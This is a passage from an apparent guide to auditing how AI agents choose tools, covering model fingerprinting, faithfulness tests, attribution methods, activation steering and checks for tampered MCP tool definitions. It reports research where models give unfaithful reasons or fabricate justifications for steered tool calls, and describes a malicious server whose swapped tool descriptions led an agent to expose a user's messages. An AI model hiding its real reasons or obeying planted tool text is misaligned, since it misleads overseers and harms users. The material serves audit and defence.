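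The auditor sends the same 20 requests to the suspect API and to a trusted copy of the model, 50 times each. Every request comes with several equivalent tools, such as three that send an email, listed in random order with descriptions of similar length. For each request, software calculates each tool's share of the choices. It then adds up the squared differences between the two sets of shares.

A permutation test checks whether the total is larger than chance would produce. The software pools the answers to each request, splits them at random into two sets, and recalculates the total. It repeats this 1,000 times. If the real total exceeds 95 percent of the shuffled totals, the auditor concludes that the two APIs behave differently.

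AgentProv told apart all 630 possible pairs of 36 open-weight models and never raised a false alarm when it compared a model with itself. It also distinguished all 36 pairs of nine OpenAI models. Two established tests that compare the models' text did equally well at telling the open-weight models apart. But when Wang and colleagues added hidden system prompts to five unchanged models, the text tests raised false alarms in 67 and 53 percent of cases, compared with 7 percent for AgentProv.

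Some changes in how a provider runs a model alter its tool preferences. Instructions for an agent framework caused a false alarm for two of six models. Compressing the model's weights to 4 bits set off the test for one of two models, but compressing them to 8 bits never did. A rejection therefore shows that tool choices have changed, but doesn't prove the provider swapped the model.

### What a model change means for an audit

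A change in behaviour matters to an audit of tool choice whatever its cause. Results from controlled tests apply only to the model and setup tested, and are out of date once either changes. Blankenstein and colleagues saw DeepSeek's choices vary unusually between runs, and found that the provider had updated the model behind a general-purpose address in the meantime. They had to collect all the DeepSeek results again.

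The shop can record the model's fingerprint when it completes an audit and take a new one on a schedule. Each check takes 1,000 queries, which Wang and colleagues put at well under a dollar per API. Ten requests with 50 repeats still separated 99.8 percent of the model pairs, but 20 requests with five repeats separated only 65.6 percent, so the auditor should cut requests before repeats. The shop should keep the original answers, because the provider may retire the old model before anyone wants a comparison. At the 5 percent threshold, weekly checks could produce two or three false alarms a year, so the shop should run a second check before acting on an alarm.

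The auditor should send the queries straight to the model's API to look for a change in the model, and through the harness to look for a change in the whole agent. The query set should include some of the shop's own tools, because AgentProv's everyday tasks can't show how the assistant chooses between `issue_refund` and `update_order_status`.

A confirmed difference between models may still be small. Blankenstein and colleagues found that most of the newer models they tested favoured many of the same tools, yet AgentProv can distinguish even closely related models. After confirming a difference, the auditor has to rerun the controlled tests on the shop's tools to learn whether the new model makes more mistakes, fewer, or different ones.

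## Explaining a single tool choice

Controlled tests show how an agent tends to choose tools, but a customer whose refund never arrived is asking about one call. In the version of order 5120 where `issue_refund` was on the shortlist, the assistant still set the status to "refunded". An auditor who asks why may want the reason the model wrote down, the parts of its context that changed the choice, or the computation inside the model that produced the call. Each supports a different statement in an audit report. In the table, activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer to produce its next word.

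| Evidence | What the auditor can report | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | The model gave this reason | Whether the reason had any effect on the call |
| Edited context | Without this instruction, the model makes the call far less often | How the model got from the instruction to the call |
| Edited activations | Altering this internal signal alters the call | Which sentence in the context gave rise to the signal |

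All of this evidence concerns why a call was likely. Identical runs can still differ, and no method explains the luck of one draw.

### Testing a stated reason

Suppose the assistant wrote, "The customer wants to cancel, so I'll update the order's status." This reason is plausible, because a cancelled order does need a new status, but it may not be what caused the call. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model produces an explanation by the same process as its other output, without access to information about how it reached the decision. The model can therefore write a reason that fits the call even if that reason played no part in it.

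The auditor can test the model's stated reason by removing the factor it cited, restarting from the recorded context and counting how often the model makes the same call. The context also held a standing instruction, "Keep order statuses up to date", which the model didn't mention in its reason. The results below are invented.

| Context | Calls to `update_order_status` |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17 of 20 |
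| Request reworded to ask only for the money back | 16 of 20 |
| Instruction about statuses removed | 4 of 20 |

The stated reason mentions the cancellation, which had almost no effect on the choice, but omits the instruction, which had a large effect. It is therefore unfaithful under the definition in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), which requires an explanation to mention a factor if and only if that factor changed the decision.

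Removing one factor may not change the tool call even if that factor matters, because something else in the context can lead to the same call. The auditor should therefore also remove the instruction and reword the request in the same rerun. The reruns shouldn't add a request to explain the choice, because that can change the decision.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test. Their system, CHIVE, has a language model try 5 to 15 edits to a prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each one. This costs one to two dollars per case. In one case, a model had invented a file name for a tool call. The cause was a formatting rule that few reviewers would have suspected, a line in the system prompt telling the model to respond with "NO other text". Without that line, the model pointed out that the file was missing.

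### What reasoning text leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an auditor might hope this text is more accurate than an explanation written afterwards. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 5,000 cases that each contained a cue about the user's preferences, such as their political views. The cue was either in the user's message or in a tool's result. When an answer followed the preference, a judge model checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer.

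All 15 models stated this decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from a user message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Instructing the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source didn't reliably help. The instruction narrowed the difference in how often models silently followed the two kinds of cue for seven models, but widened it for four. In four of the seven, the difference narrowed mainly because the models more often stayed silent about cues in user messages.

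The researchers wrote the tool call into each transcript themselves, so the experiment doesn't cover how a model chooses a tool. A second judge gave higher disclosure rates for every model, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size. Still, the shop's assistant reads emails and order notes through tools, so its reasoning may be least informative about how those emails and notes influence it.

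Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied the decision to call a tool at all, using two small reasoning models and two benchmarks. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a tool call would follow, using the models' activations before the first word of reasoning. Its AUROC was above 0.90 for every pairing of model and benchmark. AUROC is the chance that a method scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Early prediction alone doesn't show that the reasoning is fake, because the request and the tool list are often enough to determine whether a call is needed.

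The study then pushed the activations towards or away from a tool call. At the strongest settings, this flipped 11 to 79 percent of decisions. When the push produced a call the model would not otherwise have made, the reasoning usually contained a justification for it. Two judge models agreed on how to classify 161 such cases, and in 156 of them the reasoning contained invented support or a weak excuse for dismissing a constraint. For example, a user asked for a song when the only tool was `set_volume`. Without the push, the model replied that it couldn't play music, but with it, the model concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

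Pushing the model away from a tool call mostly made it hesitate instead. The experiment shows that fluent reasoning can accompany a call caused by something other than that reasoning. It can't establish that the decision came before the reasoning, because the push stayed on while the model wrote its reasoning.

Even an accurate judgement in a trace may not explain the next tool call. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search tool that had stopped returning anything relevant. When asked about each result, the agents called it useless 97 to 100 percent of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and gave an answer for at most 7 percent of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for one of 284 questions, although it got 114 of them right when the researchers made it answer at that point.

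*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that explanations are still worth reading. Other models predicted what a model would do on a variation of a question, with and without seeing its explanation of the original answer. The explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Reasoning text helped in the same way. But the paper also reports a highly misleading explanation from Claude Opus 4.5, in a dilemma where swapping the pedestrians' genders changed the decision. Even if explanations help on average, the one given for the tool call under audit may be false, so the stated reason is best used to choose which factors to check with the removal test.

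### Rescoring the call

Each rerun gives only one call, so the auditor needs many reruns to detect a modest effect. With an open-weight model, the auditor can calculate the probability of the recorded call directly. Software places the call after the context and multiplies the probabilities that the model assigns to each of the call's tokens. The auditor then removes part of the context and recalculates to see how much the probability changes. With a closed model that doesn't return token probabilities, the auditor has to estimate the call's probability from repeated runs.

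If the context still contains the model's own reasoning, such as "so I'll update the order's status", the call will remain likely whatever else the auditor removes. The auditor should take out that reasoning or have the model generate it again after each removal.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, applied rescoring to a case much like the shop's. A customer asked about a delayed shipment, and the agent issued a refund that nobody had requested. The method first adds the parts of the history one by one and notes how much each raises the support. It then examines the sentences in the most influential part:

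```
gain(part)     = log P(call | history up to this part)
                 - log P(call | history before this part)

drop(sentence) = log P(call | context)
                 - log P(call | context without the sentence)

hold(sentence) = log P(call | the sentence alone) - log P(call | context)

sentence score = drop + hold
```

A high drop means the call depended on the sentence, and a high hold means the sentence is nearly enough by itself. In the refund case, the cause was a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high scores. Qian and colleagues demonstrated the method on eight runs they constructed, too few to estimate how often it finds the right cause. The gain also depends on the order of the history, because a part that repeats an earlier one adds little.

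### Shapley values

Removing one part at a time fails to measure each part's contribution when two parts do the same work. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) illustrates this with duplicated agents. Removing either one changes nothing because its duplicate still does the work, so both appear to have contributed nothing.

Shapley values, from game theory, avoid this by averaging over every order in which the parts could be added. Suppose the assistant has called `issue_refund`, and its context contains the user's request and an email it had retrieved.

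| Context | Support for the call |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.1 |
| User's request only | 0.4 |
| Retrieved email only | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The user's request raises support from 0.1 to 0.4 if it comes first and from 0.6 to 0.9 if it comes after the email. Its Shapley value is the average of these two gains, 0.3. The email adds 0.5 in either order, so its value is 0.5. Together they account for the whole rise of 0.8. Because the email contributes more than the user's request, an auditor would want to know who sent it.

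In this example, simple removal gives the same values. But suppose support is 0.9 with either part alone or with both. Removing one part then changes nothing, so a removal test would give both a value of zero. Each part adds 0.8 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so each has a Shapley value of 0.4.

The values depend on choices that the auditor should record, including how to divide the context and which scale to use for support. An email counted as a single part may have a different value from the sum of its sentences' values. In the first example, using the logarithm of the support would raise the request's share of the total from 37.5 to 41 percent.

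The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Exact Shapley values require a score for every subset of the parts, or 256 scores for eight parts and more than a million for twenty. *AgentSHAP* (2025) therefore estimates the values from a random sample of subsets. It treats the tools as the parts and measures how much each contributed to the agent's response, which does not explain why the model chose a tool.

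### Whether the influence was authorised

A Shapley value doesn't show whether the email was allowed to influence the agent's choice. The shop may let an email supply an order number but not decide who gets paid. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) built an audit around this distinction in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*. They split each task's context into eight parts, such as the user's goal, a lookup result, an old memory and a note from outside. A rule specifies which sources may determine each decision. Each part then gets a separate label for the tool and for each argument.

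| Label | Meaning | Example for the recipient of an email to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Authorised, and supports the right answer | A trusted directory lists Alice's address |
| Invalid | Unauthorised, and offers a competing answer | An old memory names someone else |
| Neutral | Neither of these | A timestamp |

An unauthorised note that gives the right address is neutral because it doesn't support a different one. The old memory is invalid for choosing the recipient but neutral for choosing `send_email`, because it doesn't support another tool.

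The study has 450 tasks, of which the team wrote 250 and adapted the rest from two benchmarks, Tau2 and BFCL. Each task has one tool and two arguments to audit, for a total of 1,350 decisions. The scoring prompt contains the instructions, the tool definitions and the selected parts of the context, followed by "Which tool should be called next for the current task?" For an argument, the prompt names the tool and asks for the value. The score is

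```
support = sum over the answer's tokens of log(q / (1 - q))
```

where q is the probability that the model gives to a token after the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 3.2 24B and Llama 3.3 70B took part in the main scoring experiments, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite joined them for tests of generated tool calls.

In the central experiment, Liao and colleagues added one statement to a context and changed only its source label. A competing statement lowered the models' support for the right answer by 2.08 when labelled trusted and current, and still lowered it by 1.10 when labelled untrusted and external.

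| Model | Errors with nothing added | Errors with an untrusted competing statement | Answers that differed between the two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.6% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.0% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.1% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 20.5% | 28.1% | 15.0% |
| All | 6.7% | 9.5% | 5.4% |

The study's headline figure is 5.4 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for statements that supported the right answer. This figure doesn't measure harm, because a trusted and current statement may deserve to change the answer. Changing the label from trusted to untrusted corrected 4.0 percent of answers and made 1.2 percent wrong. The rise in errors from 6.7 to 9.5 percent is a better measure of unauthorised influence. These prompts included an explicit rule about which sources to trust. Without the rule, errors with an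 untrusted competing statement reached 14.9 percent.

Another experiment removed one valid part from the context, and then all the invalid parts as well. In a baggage task, the user had authorised two bags, but an old preference was for four. Qwen3-4B answered two with the full context, four without the user's authorisation, and two again once the old preference was also removed. This pattern of right, wrong and right again appeared in 2.4 percent of 12,120 comparisons. It is weak evidence that invalid parts do harm overall, because Qwen3-4B's error rate after losing a valid part was 27.4 percent with the invalid parts present and 27.3 percent without them. Keeping the invalid parts must therefore have corrected about as many answers as it spoiled.

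Liao and colleagues also scored all 256 subsets of the parts to find interactions, which are effects of a combination beyond those of its individual parts. Averaged over partial contexts, combinations with an invalid part made up 33.3 percent of the strength of the leading interactions, compared with 26.2 percent under randomly shuffled labels. When nearly all the parts were present, the difference shrank to about one percentage point. A related comparison reversed when the researchers matched invalid parts with others that offered competing answers in the same role. The interactions therefore seem to reflect competition between answers more than a lack of authority.

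To check the labels, three outside annotators relabelled 300 of the decisions. They agreed with one another on whether a part was invalid 85 percent of the time, and their consensus matched the team's labels in 79 percent of cases. The average results changed little when the researchers shuffled the parts or replaced removed parts with placeholders, but explanations of individual decisions were less stable. Placeholders changed the average share of invalid interactions by half a percentage point, but the share for a single decision by an average of 7.4 points. An auditor who explains one call this way should repeat the analysis with another way of masking and dividing the context.

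The tasks deliberately mix good and bad evidence, so these rates don't apply to deployed agents. The source labels were also written in the prompt, whereas a real agent may have to infer a source from how the text arrived. The shop could still use the labels. For each part of the refund context, the auditor would note whether it is allowed to determine the tool, the payment or the amount, and then remove the parts that are not.

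### Predicting and altering a choice from activations

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, looked for the choice inside the model. They recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes its call, and averaged them over two or three requests for the same tool. The average is that tool's vector. To push a model from tool A to tool B, they changed the activations once:

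```
new activations = old activations + strength x (vector of B - vector of A)
```

In a test with 15 made-up tools and eight models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, the push made the models name tool B in 56 to 78 percent of 210 pairs. Without it, they named tool B in at most 1 percent of pairs. On tools from real services, with newly worded requests, the push succeeded 31 to 53 percent of the time.

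At the model's last layer, the push works like a boost to the first token of tool B's name, so it can't move a model from `get_weather` to `get_news`, which start with the same token. In the middle layers of the three models that Wu and colleagues examined closely, the push switched more calls than boosting the name alone did, so the vectors capture something about the choice itself.

Predicting a model's tool choice from its activations is harder to interpret than changing that choice. Software that saw only the request identified the needed tool about as well as predictions from the activations did, so a correct prediction may reflect the request's topic rather than the model's decision. To separate the two, Wu and colleagues shuffled the tool list and examined the requests where this changed the model's answer. Predictions from Gemma 3 4B's activations matched its answer under the same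 order 172 times and its answer under the other order 75 times. For Qwen3 4B, both counts were 76.

The activations may also give some warning of wrong calls, but the shop couldn't rely on it to stop a bad refund. Errors were more common when a request was about equally close to two tool vectors, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79. However, each model made only 10 to 19 errors, and the AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.63 within the tool lists where nearly all the errors occurred.

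When an agent calls no tool, a different signal is relevant, one that controls whether the model calls a tool rather than which tool it calls. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" or "discuss", and averaged the difference in activations. Adding this average difference to the model's activations triggered a tool call on every held-out "discuss"-type request, and subtracting it prevented every call on the "write"-type requests. In long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, adding it turned 70.0 percent of text replies into tool calls, and subtracting it stopped 36.7 percent of calls.

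Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such internal evidence helps to explain ordinary behaviour. They had an agent predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change what a model did. Three tools for interpreting activations did not improve the agent's predictions over reading the transcript alone, for either of the two main models. The tools' output often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely a causal link between them.

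These methods require access to the model's weights, which a shop using Claude or GPT through an API doesn't have, so only the provider could carry out the analysis. A shop with an open-weight model could try it, but editing the context and rerunning the choice answers the customer's question more directly.

### When the right tool was never on the shortlist

For order 4417, none of these methods would explain why the assistant didn't call `issue_refund`. The search ranked that tool ninth and the harness loaded only the top five, so the model never saw its definition. The model couldn't give a reason for rejecting a tool it hadn't seen, and the auditor can't measure the effect of removing a definition that wasn't in the context. Rescoring could explain why the assistant preferred `update_order_status` to the other tools on its shortlist, but the failure happened earlier, when the shortlist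 was made.

The explanation lies in the query, the index and the scores. The auditor can also apply a removal test to the search, by deleting words from the query "change order status to refunded" and checking how the tools' ranks change. If `issue_refund` enters the top five when "status" is deleted, that word kept it out. With BM25, the software can report each word's contribution because the score is a sum of one term per query word. An embedding score doesn't divide up this way, so the shop has to rerun its search with words deleted.

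The model wrote the query, so the auditor can also explain the query as a choice. Rescoring its text with parts of the context removed might show that the model included the word "status" because of the instruction to keep statuses up to date. If so, the instruction that led the assistant to pass over `issue_refund` for order 5120 also kept the tool off the shortlist for order 4417.

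## Checking tool definitions for tampering

An agent's tool definitions often come from outside parties, such as a courier whose server offers parcel tracking. An outside party could deliberately write a definition to attract calls, whereas nobody put the word "refunded" into the description of `update_order_status` to divert refunds. The definition affects both whether the search returns a tool and whether the model then chooses it. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) shows that a planted definition can get a tool both retrieved and chosen.

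A definition can also do harm even if the agent never calls the tool, because the model reads every definition on its shortlist. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes a demonstration in which an agent was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the agent to expose the user's messages. That server presented a harmless description at installation and replaced it after its second use, so a review at installation would have found nothing wrong.

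Overt tampering seems to be rare. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, searched the source code of 14,353 servers in the public MCP registry for known patterns of hidden instructions and found none. However, the scanner could extract the tool definitions it needed to check from only about a third of the code repositories, and it couldn't detect disguised instructions.

### Approval before indexing

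If the shop indexes a tool's definition before reviewing it, a search can return the tool before the review. According to *Tool-Level Quarantine*, MCPProxy, which sits between agents and their servers, prevents this by keeping new and changed tools out of the search index and refusing to run them until someone has reviewed them. An administrator can exempt a trusted server, so an auditor should ask which servers are exempt and why.

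The reviewer should check that the description matches what the tool does, that it contains no instructions about how the agent should use other tools, and that the parameters take only data the job needs. A server may also attach hints, for example that a tool only reads data. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), clients must treat these hints as untrusted by default.

If the shop has the tool's source code, it can generate a description from the code instead of trusting the publisher's text. *TRUSTDESC* (2026) tested this with one tool from each of 12 servers. When models could choose between the original tool and a version with one feature removed, they chose the reduced version in 8.5 to 34.6 percent of cases, depending partly on which model had written the descriptions. The shop usually can't generate descriptions this way for a remote server, because it can't see the code.

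### What a hash can detect

The shop's harness already stores each definition under its hash for the audit record. It can also keep a list of approved hashes and check every definition against that list whenever a server sends its tools.

The shop can't assume that its agent software does this. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examined eight MCP clients, developer kits and scanners in September 2026. It could determine how six of them behaved, and none of the six asked for new approval when an approved tool began to accept a wider range of arguments. The documentation of the other two mentioned no such check.

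The hash has to cover the whole definition. One scanner in the survey hashed only the description and gave no warning when the parameters changed, although parameter names can strongly affect a model's choice. Every program that computes the hash also has to treat spaces and line breaks the same way. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026), 34 of 781 apparent changes were false alarms because one program had removed surrounding spaces before hashing and another had not.

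A matching hash proves that the text of a definition is unchanged, but not that it is accurate or that the tool's code is unchanged. *ETDI* (2025) proposes that publishers sign every version of a definition and that users approve each new version. This would establish who published the definition, but *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) points out that a signature does not guarantee anything about what the software does with the data it receives.

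The shop should also record each server's address. Kraishan found that 370 of 8,900 servers with more than one published version had kept their names but moved to a different host. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

### Reviewing every change

Ameur and colleagues compared 565 pairs of successive releases from 39 servers to estimate how much work such reviews involve. Reviewing every change to an existing tool's definition would have taken 2,004 approvals. Third-party servers would have needed about eight per release, and official reference servers about one every three releases. Reviewing new tools would have added 907 approvals.

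Updates that leave old calls working still need checking. Of 580 such changes to parameters, 412 let the agent send something it couldn't send before. In one real case, a tool for running commands gained a `shell` argument, which let the agent choose the program that would interpret the command. Old calls still worked, but a rule written for one interpreter no longer controlled what could run.

Ameur and colleagues therefore propose asking for approval only when a change widens what the agent can send, or when software can't rule this out. That cuts approvals from 2,004 to 645. The rule suits an audit of permissions better than an audit of tool choice, because it doesn't cover descriptions. It would have let through all 807 changes that affected only a description or title, even though these can change which tool the search returns and the model picks. The shop could use the rule to decide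 which changes need a permissions review, and still have someone read every new description.

Focusing checks on servers that have changed often would miss most changes. Bharti ranked registry entries by how often they had changed and selected the top 5 percent. These included only about 20 percent of the previously seen servers whose descriptions changed later, and about 10 percent when servers that joined later were counted too. Bharti recommends a new check whenever a hash changes, plus a regular sweep of the whole catalogue. The study tracked the registry's short summaries of servers, not tool definitions, but an organization with 1,200 tools can easily compare every hash anyway.

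### Comparing shares before and after

The auditor can replay saved requests against the old and new catalogues, using simulated tools, to see how a change affects the agent. In this invented example, the courier's server has added a tool called `settle_return`, and the auditor replays 200 refund requests.

| Tool | Shortlists before | Shortlists after | Calls before | Calls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
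| `issue_refund` | 88% | 61% | 82% | 34% |
| `update_order_status` | 90% | 88% | 9% | 8% |
| `settle_return` | | 93% | | 52% |

The new tool, `settle_return`, is displacing `issue_refund` in both retrieval and selection. `issue_refund` now appears on fewer shortlists, and when it does appear, the assistant calls it 56 percent of the time (34/61) instead of 93 percent (82/88). The auditor should remove `settle_return` from the index, read its definition, find out who added it and test whether it can return money.

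Yeon and colleagues suggest a first check that needs less computation because it runs only the search. It counts the requests whose suitable tool has dropped off the shortlist. It also calculates the Jaccard distance between the old and new shortlists, which is the fraction of all the tools on either list that appear on only one of them. If one tool in a list of five is replaced, two of the six tools appear on only one list, so the distance is 1/3.

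The auditor should calculate the shares separately for each kind of request, because a definition that diverts only large refunds would barely affect the overall average. Even then, the comparison can miss a case like the WhatsApp demonstration, where the harmful definition influences calls to another tool. The auditor should also check whether established tools have started receiving different arguments.

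### Honest changes that raise the same alarms

| Alarm | Possible honest cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A hash changes | Clearer wording or a new parameter | Compare the two versions |
| A server moves | A new hosting company | Ask the publisher through a known contact |
| A newcomer takes over calls | A better tool, or a planned change of provider | Test the tool and ask who approved it |
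| Live shares shift but no hash changes | A sale, a new model or a rebuilt index | Replay the same saved requests |

Legitimate changes to tools are common. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied the release histories of 515 servers and found that, by the latest version, 32.5 percent of the original tools had been modified and another 22.1 percent withdrawn. Simulated updates modelled on these histories lowered task scores by 13.7 percent for GPT-5.4 and 14.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A fall in success after an update is therefore weak evidence of tampering, though the shop still has to deal with it.

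### Certifying tool selection

Yeon and colleagues measured how often an agent chooses well after someone has added misleading tools to its catalogue. Each trial draws a request at random and starts with 300 benchmark tools. A language model adds five more, an embedding search shortlists ten tools, and the agent picks one. This repeats for up to ten rounds, each with five new tools based on the agent's last choice.

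A trial succeeds only if the agent makes an acceptable choice in every round, though more than one tool can be acceptable. The judge combines fixed matching rules with a language model's verdict, and it agreed with people on 93 percent of 200 outcomes. In the permission tests, choosing an administrator's tool counts as a failure.

Yeon and colleagues use exact binomial probabilities to calculate a 95 percent Clopper–Pearson upper bound from 1,000 trials. The bound is the highest success rate that would still give a 5 percent chance of seeing the observed number of successes or fewer. For example, 180 successes in 1,000 trials give an upper bound of about 20 percent. The table shows the bounds for Llama 3.1 8B.

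| Added tools | One round | Ten rounds | Ten rounds with the best defence tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seem authoritative but can't do the job | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Crowd the shortlist with near-duplicates | 55% | 20% | 45% |
| Require more permission than the user has | 77% | 65% | 82% |
| Prompt the agent to refuse | 79% | 73% | 88% |

The bound was 81 percent with no added tools. The one-round column is the fairest comparison, because passing a ten-round trial requires ten acceptable choices in a row. Even one round of authoritative-looking tools lowered the bound by 31 percentage points.

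Better retrieval alone didn't solve the problem. Ensuring that the shortlist always included a suitable tool raised the ten-round bound for authoritative-looking tools only from 20 to 43 percent.

The other three models in the main tests, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4 14B, also had bounds of about 20 percent in the two hardest conditions. Without added tools, all four models chose correctly 71 to 77 percent of the time, so their ordinary accuracy did not predict the drop. These models are small, and current large ones may do better. Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested only with tools developed against other models, and its bounds were 40 to 55 percent.

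### A lower bound from 200 tests

An upper bound can show that an agent is unreliable. To decide whether to rely on its assistant, the shop needs a lower bound. Suppose the assistant passes 200 independent tests without a failure. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is p multiplied by itself 200 times. The one-sided 95 percent lower bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

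```
p^200 = 0.05
p     = 0.05^(1/200)
      = about 0.985
```

The shop can therefore report, with 95 percent confidence, a success rate of at least about 98.5 percent, which still allows up to about 150 failures in 10,000 requests. A single failure in the 200 tests would lower the bound to about 97.7 percent. Reaching a bound of 99.9 percent would require about 3,000 tests without a failure.

The tests have to be independent. If the shop writes ten versions of each of 20 requests, and all ten versions of a request always succeed or fail together, it has only 20 independent tests, and the bound is about 86 percent.

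The bound also applies only to the model, search and catalogue tested, and to the kind of cases the shop sampled. If all 200 cases were everyday requests with the approved catalogue, the bound doesn't cover a catalogue with a planted definition. Yeon and colleagues suggest running the shortlist comparison after each catalogue update and repeating the full test if the change is large.

The shop's tests can miss attacks even if they include planted definitions, because an adversary doesn't have to pick cases at random. A failure that affects one request in 100 may go unnoticed in 200 tests, but an adversary who finds it can trigger it every time. An adversary can also invent a kind of definition that the tests didn't include.

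In Yeon and colleagues' study, a search that removed near-duplicates raised the ten-round bound for crowded shortlists from 20 to 45 percent. The bound fell back to 24 percent when the program generating the tools adapted to this defence.

If a weak adversary does damage in a test, a more capable one could do at least as much, but a good result doesn't show that the defences would hold against stronger attacks. The shop should therefore report its tampering tests separately from its everyday tests. For the tampering tests, it should state what kinds of planted definition were included and whether the testers could adapt to the defences.

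## Repairing a fault and checking the repair

Once reruns have located the stage at fault, the shop needs to repair that stage. A clearer description of `issue_refund` won't help if the assistant never searches for the tool. Most repairs also affect requests that worked before, so the shop has to test a repair on more than the request that failed.

### Repairs for each stage

| Fault | Repair | Cost |
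|---|---|---|
| No search ran | Instruct the model to search before it says it can't help | Extra searches, and the model may ignore the instruction |
| Retrieval miss | Rewrite the right tool's description | It may take requests from other tools |
| | Add search-only keywords | The same risk in the ranking, and more text to maintain |
| | Lengthen the shortlist | More tokens and more similar tools to confuse |
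| | Have the model search again with a second query | Time and tokens |
| | Pin the tool | Its definition takes up context in every conversation |
| Selection error | State where one tool's job ends and the other's begins | Longer definitions |
| | Merge duplicate tools | Permission rules and reference answers need rewriting |
| | Offer an explicit "no suitable tool" option | The model may decline requests it could serve |

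If an agent fails to search for tools, Microsoft suggests instructing it to call `tool_search` before telling the user that something is impossible. Anthropic suggests listing in the system prompt the categories of tools the model can search for. Neither guarantees a search. In *CodeCompass* (2026), the system prompt instructed a coding agent to call a particular tool before editing any file, but the agent never called it in 51 of 88 trials. If a search is essential, the harness can run one for every message, including messages that need no tool, such as "thank you".

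For order 4417, `issue_refund` ranked ninth. Expanding the shortlist from five tools to ten would have included it, but would also have added five tools to the results of every other search. Adding keywords that only the search uses, such as "refunded" and "money back", might move it into the top five without changing the tool description given to the model.

For order 5120, where the assistant saw `issue_refund` but did not choose it, a possible repair is to add "Does not move money. To pay a refund, use `issue_refund`." to the description of `update_order_status`. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of addition with GPT-4o in *DOCSCHISEL*. Stating the conditions for calling a tool raised task success by 0.75 to 11.25 percentage points across all three kinds of office work they describe.

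The shop could also change what the tool returns, for example from "success" to "Status changed, no payment made". *AT-AT* (Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a simulated airline customer falsely claimed to have booked ten hours earlier and demanded a refund. The agent paid when the lookup tool returned only the booking date, but refused when the tool also returned the hours since booking and whether the 24-hour limit had passed. Changing a tool's output requires access to its code, which the shop doesn't have for its courier's server.

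### Foundry's tuning result

In Microsoft's test of tuned search text, the retrieval hit rate rose by about 56 percent. *Command Line* adds that end-to-end accuracy rose by about 55 percent, which brought it to within about 4 percent of the accuracy when the full catalogue was shown.

If all these figures are relative, accuracy before tuning was about 62 percent of the full-catalogue level (0.96 divided by 1.55). Untuned search had therefore reduced the agent's accuracy by more than a third, and tuning recovered most of the loss. The two gains are nearly equal, which suggests that missing tools had been the main problem. Even after tuning, showing the agent every tool was slightly more accurate, so the remaining advantage of search was that it used fewer tokens.

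The post doesn't name the model or give the number of tools, the number of requests or any absolute score. It also doesn't specify whether the percentages are relative, or whether Microsoft tested the new text on different requests from those used to write it. If Microsoft used the same requests for both, the gain is probably inflated. The result is a good reason to try search-only keywords, but the shop can't use it to predict its own gain.

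### Rewritten descriptions can help or harm

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to expand the tool descriptions in MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks. The new descriptions covered each tool's purpose, usage guidelines, limitations and parameters, and included examples.

| Model | Tasks completed, before and after | Steps per task, before and after | Who ran the "before" test |
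|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2%, 29.4% | 5.2, 8.1 | An earlier study |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 19.9%, 26.0% | 7.8, 14.1 | An earlier study |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7%, 25.3% | 7.3, 14.8 | An earlier study |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 15.6%, 21.2% | 9.5, 7.0 | Hasan and colleagues |

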